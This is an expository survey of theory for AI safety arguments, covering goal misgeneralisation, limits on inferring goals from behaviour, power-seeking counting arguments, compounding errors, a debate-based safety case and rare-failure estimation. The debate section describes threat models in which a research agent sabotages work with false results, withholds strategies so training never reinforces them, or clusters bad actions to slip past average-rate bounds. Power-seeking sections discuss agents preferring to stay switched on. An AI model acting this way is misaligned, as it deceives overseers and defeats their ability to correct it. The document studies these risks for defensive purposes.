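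Direct evidence also comes from inside some networks. Richens and Everitt describe a language model that Li and others trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model represented the state of the board internally, and when the researchers changed this representation, its predicted moves changed to match. But this representation describes the current state, while the world-model theorem is about how states change.

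Whether the distinction matters depends on the property engineers want to prove. If they need only predictions about the environment, they can extract them from the policy without access to the network's weights. If they want to know what the agent itself believes, including where it is wrong, they have to assume that it has a world model and that its choices are nearly optimal according to that model. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure then recovers the agent's model. If the safety argument depends on monitoring or changing the model inside the network, engineers have to find it in the weights and activations, and the theorem doesn't show how.

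## Whether training determines what a network pursues

How a system uses an accurate world model depends on its goal. Most theorems about agents take that goal as given and describe a policy that maximises, or nearly maximises, some reward. Engineers applying such a theorem to a trained network usually assume that the network pursues the reward used in training. That requires both that the network has a definite goal and that this goal is the training objective. A high training score establishes neither claim. The reward determines how gradient descent changes the parameters, but it is not part of the finished network.

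In the cheese-in-the-corner gridworld, the cheese is always in the top-left corner during training, so the goals of reaching the cheese and reaching that corner agree throughout training but can differ afterwards.

| Situation | Where the mouse ends up | Reward for reaching the cheese | Reward for reaching the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: cheese in the corner | In the corner | 1 | 1 |
| Training: cheese in the corner | Elsewhere | 0 | 0 |
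| Use: cheese in the middle | At the cheese | 1 | 0 |
| Use: cheese in the middle | In the corner | 0 | 1 |

Reaching the cheese and reaching the corner earn the same reward in every training episode, so more episodes of the same kind can't distinguish the two goals. If the mouse later runs straight to the corner and ignores cheese in the middle of the grid, it has kept its skill but behaves as if it had the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. A mouse that gets lost in the new layout is less worrying, because it isn't using its skill for anything unintended. Because networks that do equally well in training can differ in this way, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that standard testing is not enough to show that a widely used general system is safe.

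### What behaviour can reveal about a goal

Even if an observer watched a system in many situations, some ambiguity about its goal would remain, but much of it is harmless. Doubling every reward changes no decisions. Adding a bonus of 5 for entering a corridor and a penalty of 5 for leaving it also changes no decisions, if every delivery begins and ends outside the corridor and later rewards count as much as immediate ones.

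In 2023, Skalse and others worked out which differences between reward functions leave various kinds of behavioural data unchanged. Some of these differences matter once the environment changes. Suppose pressing a button is equally likely to lead to result X or result Y. One reward function gives 1 for either result, and another gives 2 for X and 0 for Y. Pressing the button is worth an average of 1 under both functions, so both lead to the same choices. If a fault then makes Y 90% likely, pressing it is still worth 1 under the first function but only 0.2 under the second.

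The problem gets much worse if the observer doesn't know how well the system pursues its goal. A chess player who loses may be trying to win and playing badly, or trying to lose and succeeding. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies this problem for people, whose preferences an AI might try to infer, but the argument applies to any policy. The paper defines a planner as a function that turns a reward function into a policy, including whatever mistakes the person makes. The observer knows the policy π completely and looks for a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

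Three artificial pairs always fit:

- a planner that produces π whatever the reward, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π does in each state and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

Any reward function fits any policy, because the planner's output need not depend on the reward. This ambiguity can lead to high regret. Suppose an assistant must choose between two options for someone, one worth 1 and the other −1, without knowing which is which. The best it can do is toss a coin, which has an expected regret of 1, half the maximum of 2. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a general theorem by Everitt and others, which shows that whatever policy the assistant follows, its regret under some reward function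 is at least half the largest regret possible.

Preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't help here. Suppose the simplest planner and reward function that fit the policy take a million bits to describe together. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy, and a further program of perhaps 200 bits turns the policy into one of the artificial pairs. Each artificial pair therefore takes at most about 1,000,200 bits, which is close to the minimum. Reversing the signs of both a planner and its reward function also takes only a short program, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's real preferences from their opposite. The proof assumes a programming language in which these operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages.

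Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that any description people would accept as reasonable is much more complex than the artificial ones. It would have to specify the size of every bias, including how much more irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle questions that cultures answer differently, and that one person may answer differently when asked in a different order. They conclude that inferring preferences requires normative assumptions about what counts as a plausible goal or as rational behaviour, which observation can't supply.

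Kosoy thinks that behaviour can reveal a goal if the system is enough of an agent. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she proposes a measure of agency that is high when a policy achieves some goal well and the goal is much simpler to describe than the policy. Roughly, the measure is the length of the shortest policy that achieves the goal at least as well, minus the number of bits needed to describe the goal and the prior. Suppose a policy takes 10,000 bits, the goal and prior take 300, and the shortest policy that does as well takes 8,000. The difference is 7,700 bits. The contrived goal of following exactly this policy takes about 10,000 bits to describe, so its difference is about zero. The reversed goal also fails, because the policy is bad at achieving it.

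This reply avoids the artificial pairs by assuming that the system pursues its goal well, which is a normative assumption. This assumption is more plausible for a highly capable system than for a person, but the details are unsettled. Kosoy conjectured that if one policy is ideal for two goals, the goals must be equivalent in a certain local sense. She later said the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions may be true. She also expects the inferred goal to be exact only for a perfect agent. For an imperfect agent, the error in the inferred goal could cancel the benefit of pursuing it more skilfully. Engineers have evidence about a network that they lack about a person, including its weights and its whole training history.

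### Training against the worst case

Another approach is to choose a training objective that excludes the wrong behaviour, so that nobody has to infer the goal afterwards. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that one such objective exists. They call each possible situation a level and compare the true goal with a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is best for the proxy falls short of the best possible result on the true goal by more than C. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the levels in training and a larger share β of those in use.

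The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which aims for the highest average return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and training gets within ε of the best average. If α is no more than ε, some policy that meets this standard is best for the proxy goal in use but falls short on the true goal by more than βC. A policy that pursues the proxy can meet the standard because it loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. For example, if α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.95 and C = 0.8, a policy can meet the training standard and still fall short by more than 0.76 in use. The theorem shows that this can happen, but not how likely it is, because it makes no assumption about inductive bias.

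The alternative is minimax regret. An adversary chooses the levels where the current policy has the most regret, and training tries to make this worst-case regret as small as possible:

minimise over policies π: max over levels θ of G(π; θ)

Here G(π; θ) is the regret of policy π in level θ. If the policy can see which level it is in, some policy is best in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level, and therefore on any mixture of levels it meets in use. If the mouse ignores cheese in the middle of the maze, the adversary can keep putting cheese there until the mouse stops ignoring it. If the policy can't see everything that matters about the level, the bound also has to include the regret that no policy could avoid.

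In a composite argument, this changes the linking assumption. Line 2 now only requires that the adversary could have chosen every situation that arises in use, not that the distribution in use matches the one in training. The learning claim becomes harder to establish because it must cover the worst level instead of the average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that engineers can train the network on distinguishing levels once the adversary finds them, and that the reward is reliable in those levels. If a designer never considered a situation, the reward for it may be wrong, and training against the worst case will then reinforce the mistake.

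They tested the idea in three types of maze. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was sensible, but the distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. The standard method, domain randomisation, drew levels from a fixed distribution. The two adversarial methods kept a stock of high-regret levels for further training, and one also edited them to make similar levels. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and then tested the policies on distinguishing levels only.

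With domain randomisation, the mouse kept pursuing the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and keys mazes, and about 1% in the dish mazes. In the corner mazes, every adversarial method produced the right behaviour at 1%, and some did at lower shares. The best results came from the level-editing method when it could calculate each level's highest possible return exactly. It was very robust in all three types of maze at every share above zero, and it could succeed even at zero if its edits could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

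That exact calculation is possible only in simple environments. Without it, the adversary estimated regret by comparing the policy's latest return with the highest return it had ever achieved on the same level. In the keys mazes, this estimate was so poor that the editing method did worse than domain randomisation. Chests are rare in these mazes, so the mouse seldom achieved the best possible return by chance. Suppose the best policy would open three chests, but no attempt has opened more than one. If the current policy opens one, its estimated regret is zero although its true regret is two chests, and the adversary drops a level that it should keep. The same problem would be larger for a language model working on a long project, because nobody knows how well the project could have gone.

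The theorem is also about behaviour. A policy with low regret in every available level acts as if it had the intended goal in those levels, which may be all an engineer needs. But in a situation the adversary cannot generate, two goals that lead to the same behaviour in those levels can again lead to different behaviour.

### Counting arguments for power-seeking

Power-seeking is a useful test of whether a theorem about ideal agents can carry over to trained ones. The worry is that agents with many different goals would all have reason to stay switched on and gather resources. Suppose a robot can switch itself off, which leads to one final state, or stay on and choose among three others. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to these four states, and in 18 of them the best state requires the robot to stay on. In 2021, Turner and others proved more generally that in environments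 with suitable symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open.

The theorem applies to optimal policies, and "most" refers to a count of reward functions. It doesn't describe what training produces. An engineer who gives the highest reward for switching off has chosen one of the other 6 assignments, and an optimal robot would then switch itself off.

Krakovna and Kramár brought the argument closer to trained systems in 2023. They counted only goals consistent with the training rewards and assumed that the agent has learned one of these, chosen at random. If the robot's training never included the four final states, all 24 assignments remain possible and the robot stays on with 75% probability. This result replaces the assumption that the agent has the intended goal with the assumptions that it has learned some goal and that training doesn't favour some compatible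 goals over others.

The assumption of a random choice is the weaker of the two, since training has an inductive bias. If training made each goal that favours switching off nine times as likely as each of the others, the probability of staying on would be 18/(18 + 54), or 25%. The bias could also make power-seeking more likely if, as Elliott and colleagues conjecture, seeking resources is simpler to represent than a separate strategy for each training environment. Their experiment had no resources to gather, and nobody has compared the complexity of the two kinds of policy.

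### Whether trained models have stable goals

All these arguments suppose that the trained network has a goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask instead whether models fail consistently, as a capable system with the wrong goal would, or erratically. They ran models many times on each task, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

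Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its results differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose a programming task has ten tests. One agent always passes the same seven and fails the other three. Its mean squared error is 0.3 and its error-incoherence is zero. A second agent passes each test with probability 0.7. Its error is also 0.3, but its squared bias is 0.09 and its variance is 0.21, so its error-incoherence is 70%.

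The experiments covered science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, and used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Across these tasks, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions also need more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues controlled for difficulty by dividing the attempts at each science question by length. The longer half was considerably more incoherent, although its accuracy was about the same. They found a similar pattern in the programming tasks when they divided attempts by the number of actions.

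Larger models were not consistently more coherent. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became more coherent, while on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. Comparing models of different accuracy can mislead because incoherence can rise as failures become rarer. For the second agent above, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so raising the pass rate to 90% would raise incoherence to 90% while cutting failures by two-thirds. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question mostly avoids this problem because their accuracy hardly differs.

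Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. They interpret this as learning the right objective sooner than learning to pursue it reliably over many steps. They think advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue the wrong goal consistently. One reason they give is that systems which optimise a fixed objective are an infinitesimal share of all possible dynamical systems. This argument has the same weakness as the counting arguments for power-seeking, because training does not pick systems at random, and developers now train models to succeed at long tasks.

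The results are better evidence about reliability than about goals. A chess player who always wants to win may still play a different losing move each time, which the measure would record as high variance. The tasks also had clear correct answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training objective for these tasks was not seriously wrong. Where the objective is wrong, they expect bias to dominate as models become more capable, and this case worries people who study goal misgeneralisation. The models all date from 2025, so the findings may not hold for later ones.

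Erratic failures still count as regret in a composite argument. Averaging the answers from several attempts reduces the variance in proportion to the number of attempts, and Hägele and colleagues confirmed this for groups of up to 32. But a robot crossing a room full of people can't average 32 attempts, because later attempts can't undo a collision on the first.

### A network as several agents

A network might also have several goals whose influence varies with the situation. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, develop a theory of such combinations. They represent each sub-agent by a probability distribution Pᵢ over outcomes, and treat the outcomes it makes likely as the ones it favours. An outcome o is worth log Pᵢ(o) to sub-agent i, which matches the log loss used to train language models. The whole network's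 distribution is

P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ · P₂(o)^β₂ · …

where the weights βᵢ add up to one. This form suits neural networks because most of them add up scores for each possible output and then turn the totals into probabilities, and adding scores multiplies probabilities. A sub-agent gains from the combination if its expected value of log Pᵢ is at least as high under P as under its own distribution.

Two different sub-agents can both gain when there are three outcomes, but not when there are only two. With two outcomes, if one sub-agent gives outcome A a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.6, the combined probability lies between these, so the first one loses. With three outcomes, if the distributions are (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and (0.90, 0.01, 0.09) and the weights are equal, the combination is about (0.94, 0.03, 0.03). Each sub-agent's expected value rises from −0.358 to −0.318, because the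 combination puts more probability on the outcome they both favour and less on the ones they disagree about. Lee and colleagues also prove that the sub-agents can't all gain if the network simply averages their distributions, and that some groups can't all gain whatever their weights.

The theory could help explain why a network does or doesn't keep a stable mixture of tendencies. If a prompt changes the weights of the tendencies in that mixture, the goal that best describes the whole network changes too. But the theorems concern which combinations are possible, and many sets of sub-agents can produce the same output distribution. Showing that a trained network contains a particular set would require evidence from its internal activity. Kosoy responds to a similar objection, that people may consist of several agents, by proposing to start with the simplest model and extend it only when it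 clearly fails. She also thinks several agents might behave as one because they have reason to cooperate.

### Bounding the difference between two learned goals

Some researchers hope for a more ambitious theorem. Human values come partly from learning, so a general theory of learning might describe both a person and a network, and prove that the goals the two processes produce differ by no more than some maximum amount. Such a result would be worth having, because the step from similar goals to acceptable behaviour is short. Let V₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the person's goal and V₂(π) its expected return under the network's. Suppose the two goals never differ by more than d in the return they give to any possible course of events. If π₁ is the best policy for the person, and the network's policy π₂ is within ε of the best for its own goal, then

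V₁(π₁) − V₁(π₂) ≤ [V₂(π₁) + d] − [V₂(π₂) − d] ≤ 2d + ε

With d = 0.03 and ε = 0.02, the person loses at most 0.08 by letting the network act.

The difficulty is establishing d, which has to be a maximum over everything that could happen, including events that neither learner has met, because a capable agent may steer towards the outcomes that its own goal overvalues. An average over the training episodes is not enough. For the cheese and corner goals, the average difference is zero but the maximum is 1, and the bound then allows the person to lose everything.

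A proof would also have to solve the problem of value ontology, so that both goals are about the same things. It would need a rule for inferring a goal from each learner, and the results of Armstrong and Mindermann imply that this rule must contain normative assumptions. The bound would have to hold after further learning, which might change either goal. Beliefs matter too, because a network with the right goal but a very different prior from the user's could still do things the user would never have endorsed. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy counts an AI as aligned if it approximately maximises the user's utility as judged by the user's own beliefs, updated on whatever further evidence the AI has.

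Singular learning theory is one candidate for the learning claim, since it covers a very wide class of learners, but so far its formulas contain only regret and complexity. Two policies can have the same regret in training and the same LLC, yet head for opposite corners of a maze that training never included. Minimax-regret training does not require comparing goals, but someone must score the network's behaviour by the person's goal in every situation the adversary can create.

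## From a low average error to a bound on catastrophic actions

A network that pursues the intended goal can still make mistakes, and some are far worse than others. A 1% failure rate over 1,000 deliveries could mean 10 late parcels or 10 deaths. Theories of learning mostly bound an average, such as the loss per prediction or the regret per task, but a safety claim often concerns a few actions that should never happen.

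Assigning a larger loss to the worst outcomes doesn't solve this by itself, because the margins in Hoeffding's inequality and in the generalisation bounds grow with the largest possible loss. If a death counts as a loss of 1,000,000, the parcel robot's margin of 0.012 after 10,000 test deliveries becomes about 12,000 per delivery, so the bound still allows one death in about 80 deliveries.

### What a failure-free test shows

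If a system passes N independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is at most about 3/N, with 95% confidence. This is because a system that fails with probability p on each trial passes all N with probability (1 − p)^N, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/N. For a robot that makes 10,000 test deliveries without a collision, the upper limit is 0.0003, or 300 collisions per million deliveries.

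Small rates matter when people use a system on a large scale. A failure with a probability of one in a million occurs at least once in a million episodes with probability

1 − (1 − 10^(−6))^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case, in which a model answers a million queries a day and produces an average of one harmful output a day. Some days have several harmful outputs, and about 37% have none.

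For a 99% chance of no catastrophe in a million episodes, the chance of catastrophe per episode can be at most one in 100 million. Showing this by testing would take about 300 million trials without a failure, or 570 years of robot time if each trial lasts one minute. The trials would also have to come from the same distribution as the episodes in deployment.

### How errors compound over a task

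Long tasks add another difficulty, because one mistake can lead to more. Ross and Bagnell studied this in 2010 for networks that learn to imitate an expert from records of the expert's work. Let ε be the average rate at which the network's action differs from the expert's, measured in the situations the expert reaches. If a task has H steps and each step pays between 0 and 1, the network's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by at most the order of

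ε·H²

One factor of H comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can ruin. If a car drifts off the road, the network may be in a situation that the expert never recorded and may choose badly at every remaining step. With ε = 0.0001 and H = 1,000, the network makes a mistake in about 9.5% of tasks. If each first mistake ruins the rest of the task, the expected loss is about 48 steps.

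Ignoring constants, the formula gives a bound of 100 on the loss. This is below the maximum possible loss of 1,000, but it is useless to an engineer who needs fewer than one bad step per task. For tasks of 10,000 steps, the same error rate gives a bound of 10,000, which is the entire reward.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, improved this result for networks that minimise log loss. If n is the number of recorded tasks and Π is the set of candidate policies, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

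J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R·ln(2|Π|/δ)/n

where J is expected total reward, π* is the expert, π̂ is the trained network and R is the largest total reward a task can pay. H does not appear in the formula, although R equals H if every step can pay up to 1.

The improvement comes from considering whole tasks instead of single steps. Suppose a candidate policy would depart from the expert somewhere in 1% of tasks. Each record then has a 1% chance of exposing the difference, so the probability that the candidate agrees with all of 1,000 records is only 0.00004. The network and the expert act identically until the first departure, so the chance of a departure is the same whichever of them is acting. After a departure, the network can lose at most R.

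With 2^1,000 candidate policies, 100,000 records, δ = 0.05 and R = 1, the new limit on the loss is about 0.056. For tasks of 1,000 steps, the older analysis gives a limit of about 7, ignoring constants, which is above the maximum possible loss of 1. The proof also limits the chance of any departure from the expert to about 5.6%, so if the expert never causes a catastrophe, the network causes one in at most about 5.6% of tasks. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 5.6 billion records.

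The bound requires that Π contains the expert's policy, that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that training finds the candidate with the lowest log loss. It avoids the extra factor of H only if the network uses the same parameters at every step, as transformers do, because ln |Π| grows with H when each step has separate parameters.

If the expert sometimes varies its actions, the limit can shrink as slowly as 1/√n, so halving it can take four times as many records. In the worst case, the number of records must again grow with H² when the reward at every step can be as high as 1. This weaker result is the one that applies to language models that imitate human writers. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that regret did not grow with the length of the task, but their results for language generation were less clear.

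### Correction during use

An expert can also correct the network in the situations that the network itself reaches. How much this helps depends on how much reward one wrong action loses if the expert then takes over. A parcel robot that can always recover from a wrong turn in three steps loses at most 3 units of reward, but if the turn leads into a trap, it may lose all the remaining reward. Foster and colleagues prove that, even where a wrong action loses little reward, such correction can't improve on their bound for every set of policies, though it can help when the network has separate parameters for each step.

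Continued correction also has some guarantees that hold even when the inputs change. The halving algorithm is the simplest example. Suppose a million rules each classify an action as safe or unsafe, and one of them is always right. The learner follows the majority of the remaining rules, finds out the correct answer, and discards every rule that was wrong. Each mistake removes at least half of the rules, so the learner makes at most 19 mistakes over any number of tasks, even if an adversary chooses them.

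The guarantee limits the number of mistakes but not their timing or severity, so any one of the 19 could be catastrophic. If the learner receives corrections only after every 100 tasks, it could make up to 1,900 mistakes. When no rule is always right, typical guarantees instead limit regret to the order of √T over T decisions. AISI has the same reservation about continually training a system while it is in use, because this limits average regret but still permits single errors.

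### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) combines an online-learning guarantee with game theory and claims about training. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues describe it as the first safety case sketch whose central evidence is theory about training methods rather than evaluation results. Its structure closely matches that of a composite argument.

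The system is a somewhat superhuman agent that does AI research inside a company. It works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The main danger in the sketch is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results that people can't easily check. Developers therefore train it through debate. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a model that simulates human judgement decides the winner, and the winner gets a reward.

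Buhl and colleagues make four main claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither debater could gain much by changing its policy.
2. In every such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a limit ε.
4. A system with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome where it is used.

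Claim 1 is the learning claim and claim 2 is the agent theorem. Claims 3 and 4 connect both to the system in use.

#### Why honesty should win

An exhaustive examination of a question would expand every argument and counterargument and ask a judge about every endpoint. If each claim splits into five others and there are six levels, the judge must consider 15,625 endpoints. A debate follows one path through this tree of arguments. Good debaters should steer towards the decisive point, so the result indicates what the full examination would have found. Mathematicians have proved that this works for a very large class of questions if the debaters have unlimited computing power.

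Real debaters can get stuck on an obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither side can feasibly find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses the example of deciding whether a number is prime. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime because it has no factor in any of a million ranges. A fast test can show that the number is not prime, so at least one of the million claims is false. Finding a false claim may require factoring the number, and an opponent who checks a range at random will almost certainly pick one where the claim is true.

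In prover-estimator debate, the prover divides its argument into subclaims and the estimator assigns each a probability. Suppose exactly one of 100 subclaims is false and nobody can tell which. The estimator can assign 99% to each. These estimates imply that one subclaim is probably false, so the argument fails. The prover could gain only by finding a subclaim whose estimate is noticeably wrong, which neither side can do.

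The protocol needs stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities do not change the final answer. Suppose a conclusion requires 100 independent subclaims to be true. It has a probability of 90% if each subclaim has a probability of 99.9%, but only 37% if each has 99%. When stability fails, the protocol gives no answer, which is safe but makes the system less useful. Nobody knows how many research questions are stable.

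Even the exhaustive examination might give wrong answers. Random errors by human judges should average out during training, but shared biases will not. A debater might also use a word in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the endpoints would not notice. Some true claims about research may depend on experience that nobody can turn into a step-by-step argument.

#### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

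The developers can observe that further training brings little improvement, but this shows at most that the debaters have reached a local equilibrium. There may be better strategies that small changes in the parameters do not reach. Buhl and colleagues note that efficient algorithms can find equilibria in related games small enough to write out as a table, which they offer as weak evidence that training can get past a local equilibrium. Debate is too large to write out this way, and the debaters are trained by gradient descent instead of one of those algorithms.

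A capable model might also deliberately avoid some strategies that would earn more reward, so that training never reinforces them. Progress would then level off even though the model was still far from the equilibrium. The safety case therefore needs an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model is not giving up substantial reward. Buhl and colleagues think getting this evidence is a better-defined problem than detecting bad intentions, but they do not know how to solve it robustly.

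#### From the error rate to the outcome

During use, debates continue to score every answer and action, and the developers retrain the model every k steps. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, and T the number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the total regret compared with an aligned system is at most of the order of ρ·k·√T. If a fraction ε′ of errors escapes the debate, the limit becomes

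ρ·k·√T + ρ·ε′·T

With ρ = 0.01, k = 100 and ε′ = 0.01, the two terms are 1,000 and 100 after a million decisions, ignoring constants. After 100 million decisions, both are 10,000, and from then on the second term, which comes from errors that debate misses, is larger. If one decision could cause a loss of a million instead of 0.01, both terms would be 100 million times as large. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict the argument to low-stakes settings, where ρ·k is small compared with the total value at stake.

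Claim 4 assumes that a successful act of sabotage requires at least Z bad actions in one run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, 1% of actions are bad on average, and Z is 30. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of 30 or more in one run is about one in five million. But a model that coordinates its bad actions could have the same average rate by taking 30 in one run out of three and none in the others. So the average alone shows only that the chance of sabotage is at most one in three. To prove a lower chance, engineers need a limit on the number of bad actions in each run, or evidence that bad actions do not cluster.

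Buhl and colleagues account for coordination by treating every error as the worst one possible, and they reset the datacentre so that errors can't accumulate from run to run. They also propose holding several independent debates about the finished paper, and the company would use the paper only if it passes all of them. These precautions depend on the datacentre being isolated and the reset working as intended.

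| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| Honest answers win in equilibrium | Proved for prover-estimator debate on stable questions, if the judgements it relies on are correct |
| Relevant questions are stable | Open |
| Judges have no serious shared bias | Partly tested. Debate has helped judges who knew less than the debaters, but the benefit has not carried over to cases where this difference was small or absent |
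| Training finds the global equilibrium | Open, with weak evidence from small games |
| The model explores enough | Open |
| Online training limits total regret | Proved under the low-stakes assumptions |
| Sabotage takes many bad actions | A judgement from studying possible attacks |

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". If a single action can cause a catastrophe, claim 4 fails immediately, and claim 3 fails because correction would come too late. They suggest applying debate to candidate actions before the system carries one out. AISI lists two open questions, whether this can work and whether developers can limit what a system can do in the remaining error cases.

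### Estimating failures too rare to observe

In high-stakes settings, engineers want to estimate the probability of a failure before one happens. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods for this on transformers with one, two or four layers. The task was to estimate how often random inputs make a particular token the model's top choice. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, while finding the true values took 4.3 billion runs.

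One approach is importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose the event has a probability of one in a million, and the new distribution makes every triggering input 100,000 times as likely. In 1,000 samples, the event occurs about 100 times. Weighting each occurrence by 1/100,000 and dividing the total by 1,000 gives an estimate of about one in a million.

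Another approach records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines parts from different inputs. With 65,000 records, this gives more than four billion combinations, some of which may produce the rare token. The calculation assumes that the parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

Both approaches gave better estimates than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling gave the best. But importance sampling requires finding inputs that trigger the event, which is sometimes infeasible. If a model computed a cryptographic hash, for example, nobody could feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but the probability of that output would be easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. Wu and Hilton therefore remain interested in methods that use internal activity. Their experiments covered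 only single-token outputs and inputs with independent tokens, a much simpler setting than an agent carrying out a plan over several days.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest events on the same benchmark as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which engineers would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu's method divides a rare event into stages that are each much more common. For example, if a tenth of the samples that reach each of six successive thresholds pass it, the event has a probability of one in a million. They apply these thresholds to internal activity simulated from a fitted distribution, so their estimates depend on how well that distribution matches the real one.

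When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the staged method did better than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombination did best because it tends to overestimate. That bias is usually preferable in a safety argument, but a tendency to overestimate does not guarantee an upper bound.

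Other work estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Importance sampling with a deliberately less safe version of each model matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. But even harmless rewording of a request could change the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one prompt is weak evidence about similar prompts.

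Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this variation between prompts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They measure the probability of a bad output for each prompt in a small test set and extrapolate how the highest probability, p, rises with the number of prompts. In their formula, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. If p is one in a million among 100 prompts and one in 10,000 among 1,000, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so the factor is two-thirds. The forecast for p is then about 0.002 among 10,000 prompts and 0.017 among 100,000.

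When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of the worst prompt, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. They assume that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, so the forecasts cover an increase in the number of prompts but not a change in their distribution.

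Researchers have since extended rare-event estimation to longer outputs and larger models. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model but repeatedly shift sampling effort towards unfinished answers that seem likely to end in the rare event. They identify these answers from the model's internal activity, so they don't need to train another model to find failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that such training is hard because ordinary runs provide few examples to learn from, only one per million if the event happens once in a million runs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a small story-writing model assigned high probabilities to some texts with readability scores far outside the range of its training data. Extrapolating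 from typical outputs could miss such texts.

Estimates of tiny probabilities could also help with distribution shift. Wu and Hilton suggest testing a model on a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input it might meet. If no input is more than a million times as likely in use as in this distribution, a failure rate of one in a trillion on the broad distribution implies a rate of at most one in a million in use. This would require a much more accurate estimate than current methods have shown for large models, as well as a formal test for catastrophe. Another model could serve as this test, but it might make mistakes more often than catastrophes occur.

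### What developers now ask for

According to Buhl and colleagues, several AI companies have committed to writing safety cases, or similar documents, for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that a safety case applies only to a given context. A case for an offline research agent would therefore not cover the same model with internet access.

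OpenAI now asks for evidence earlier because of its recent experience with a long-running model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of the model revealed new kinds of failure that existing evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and began to monitor whole sequences of actions, then restored limited access. It observes that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions, a practical example of compounding errors.

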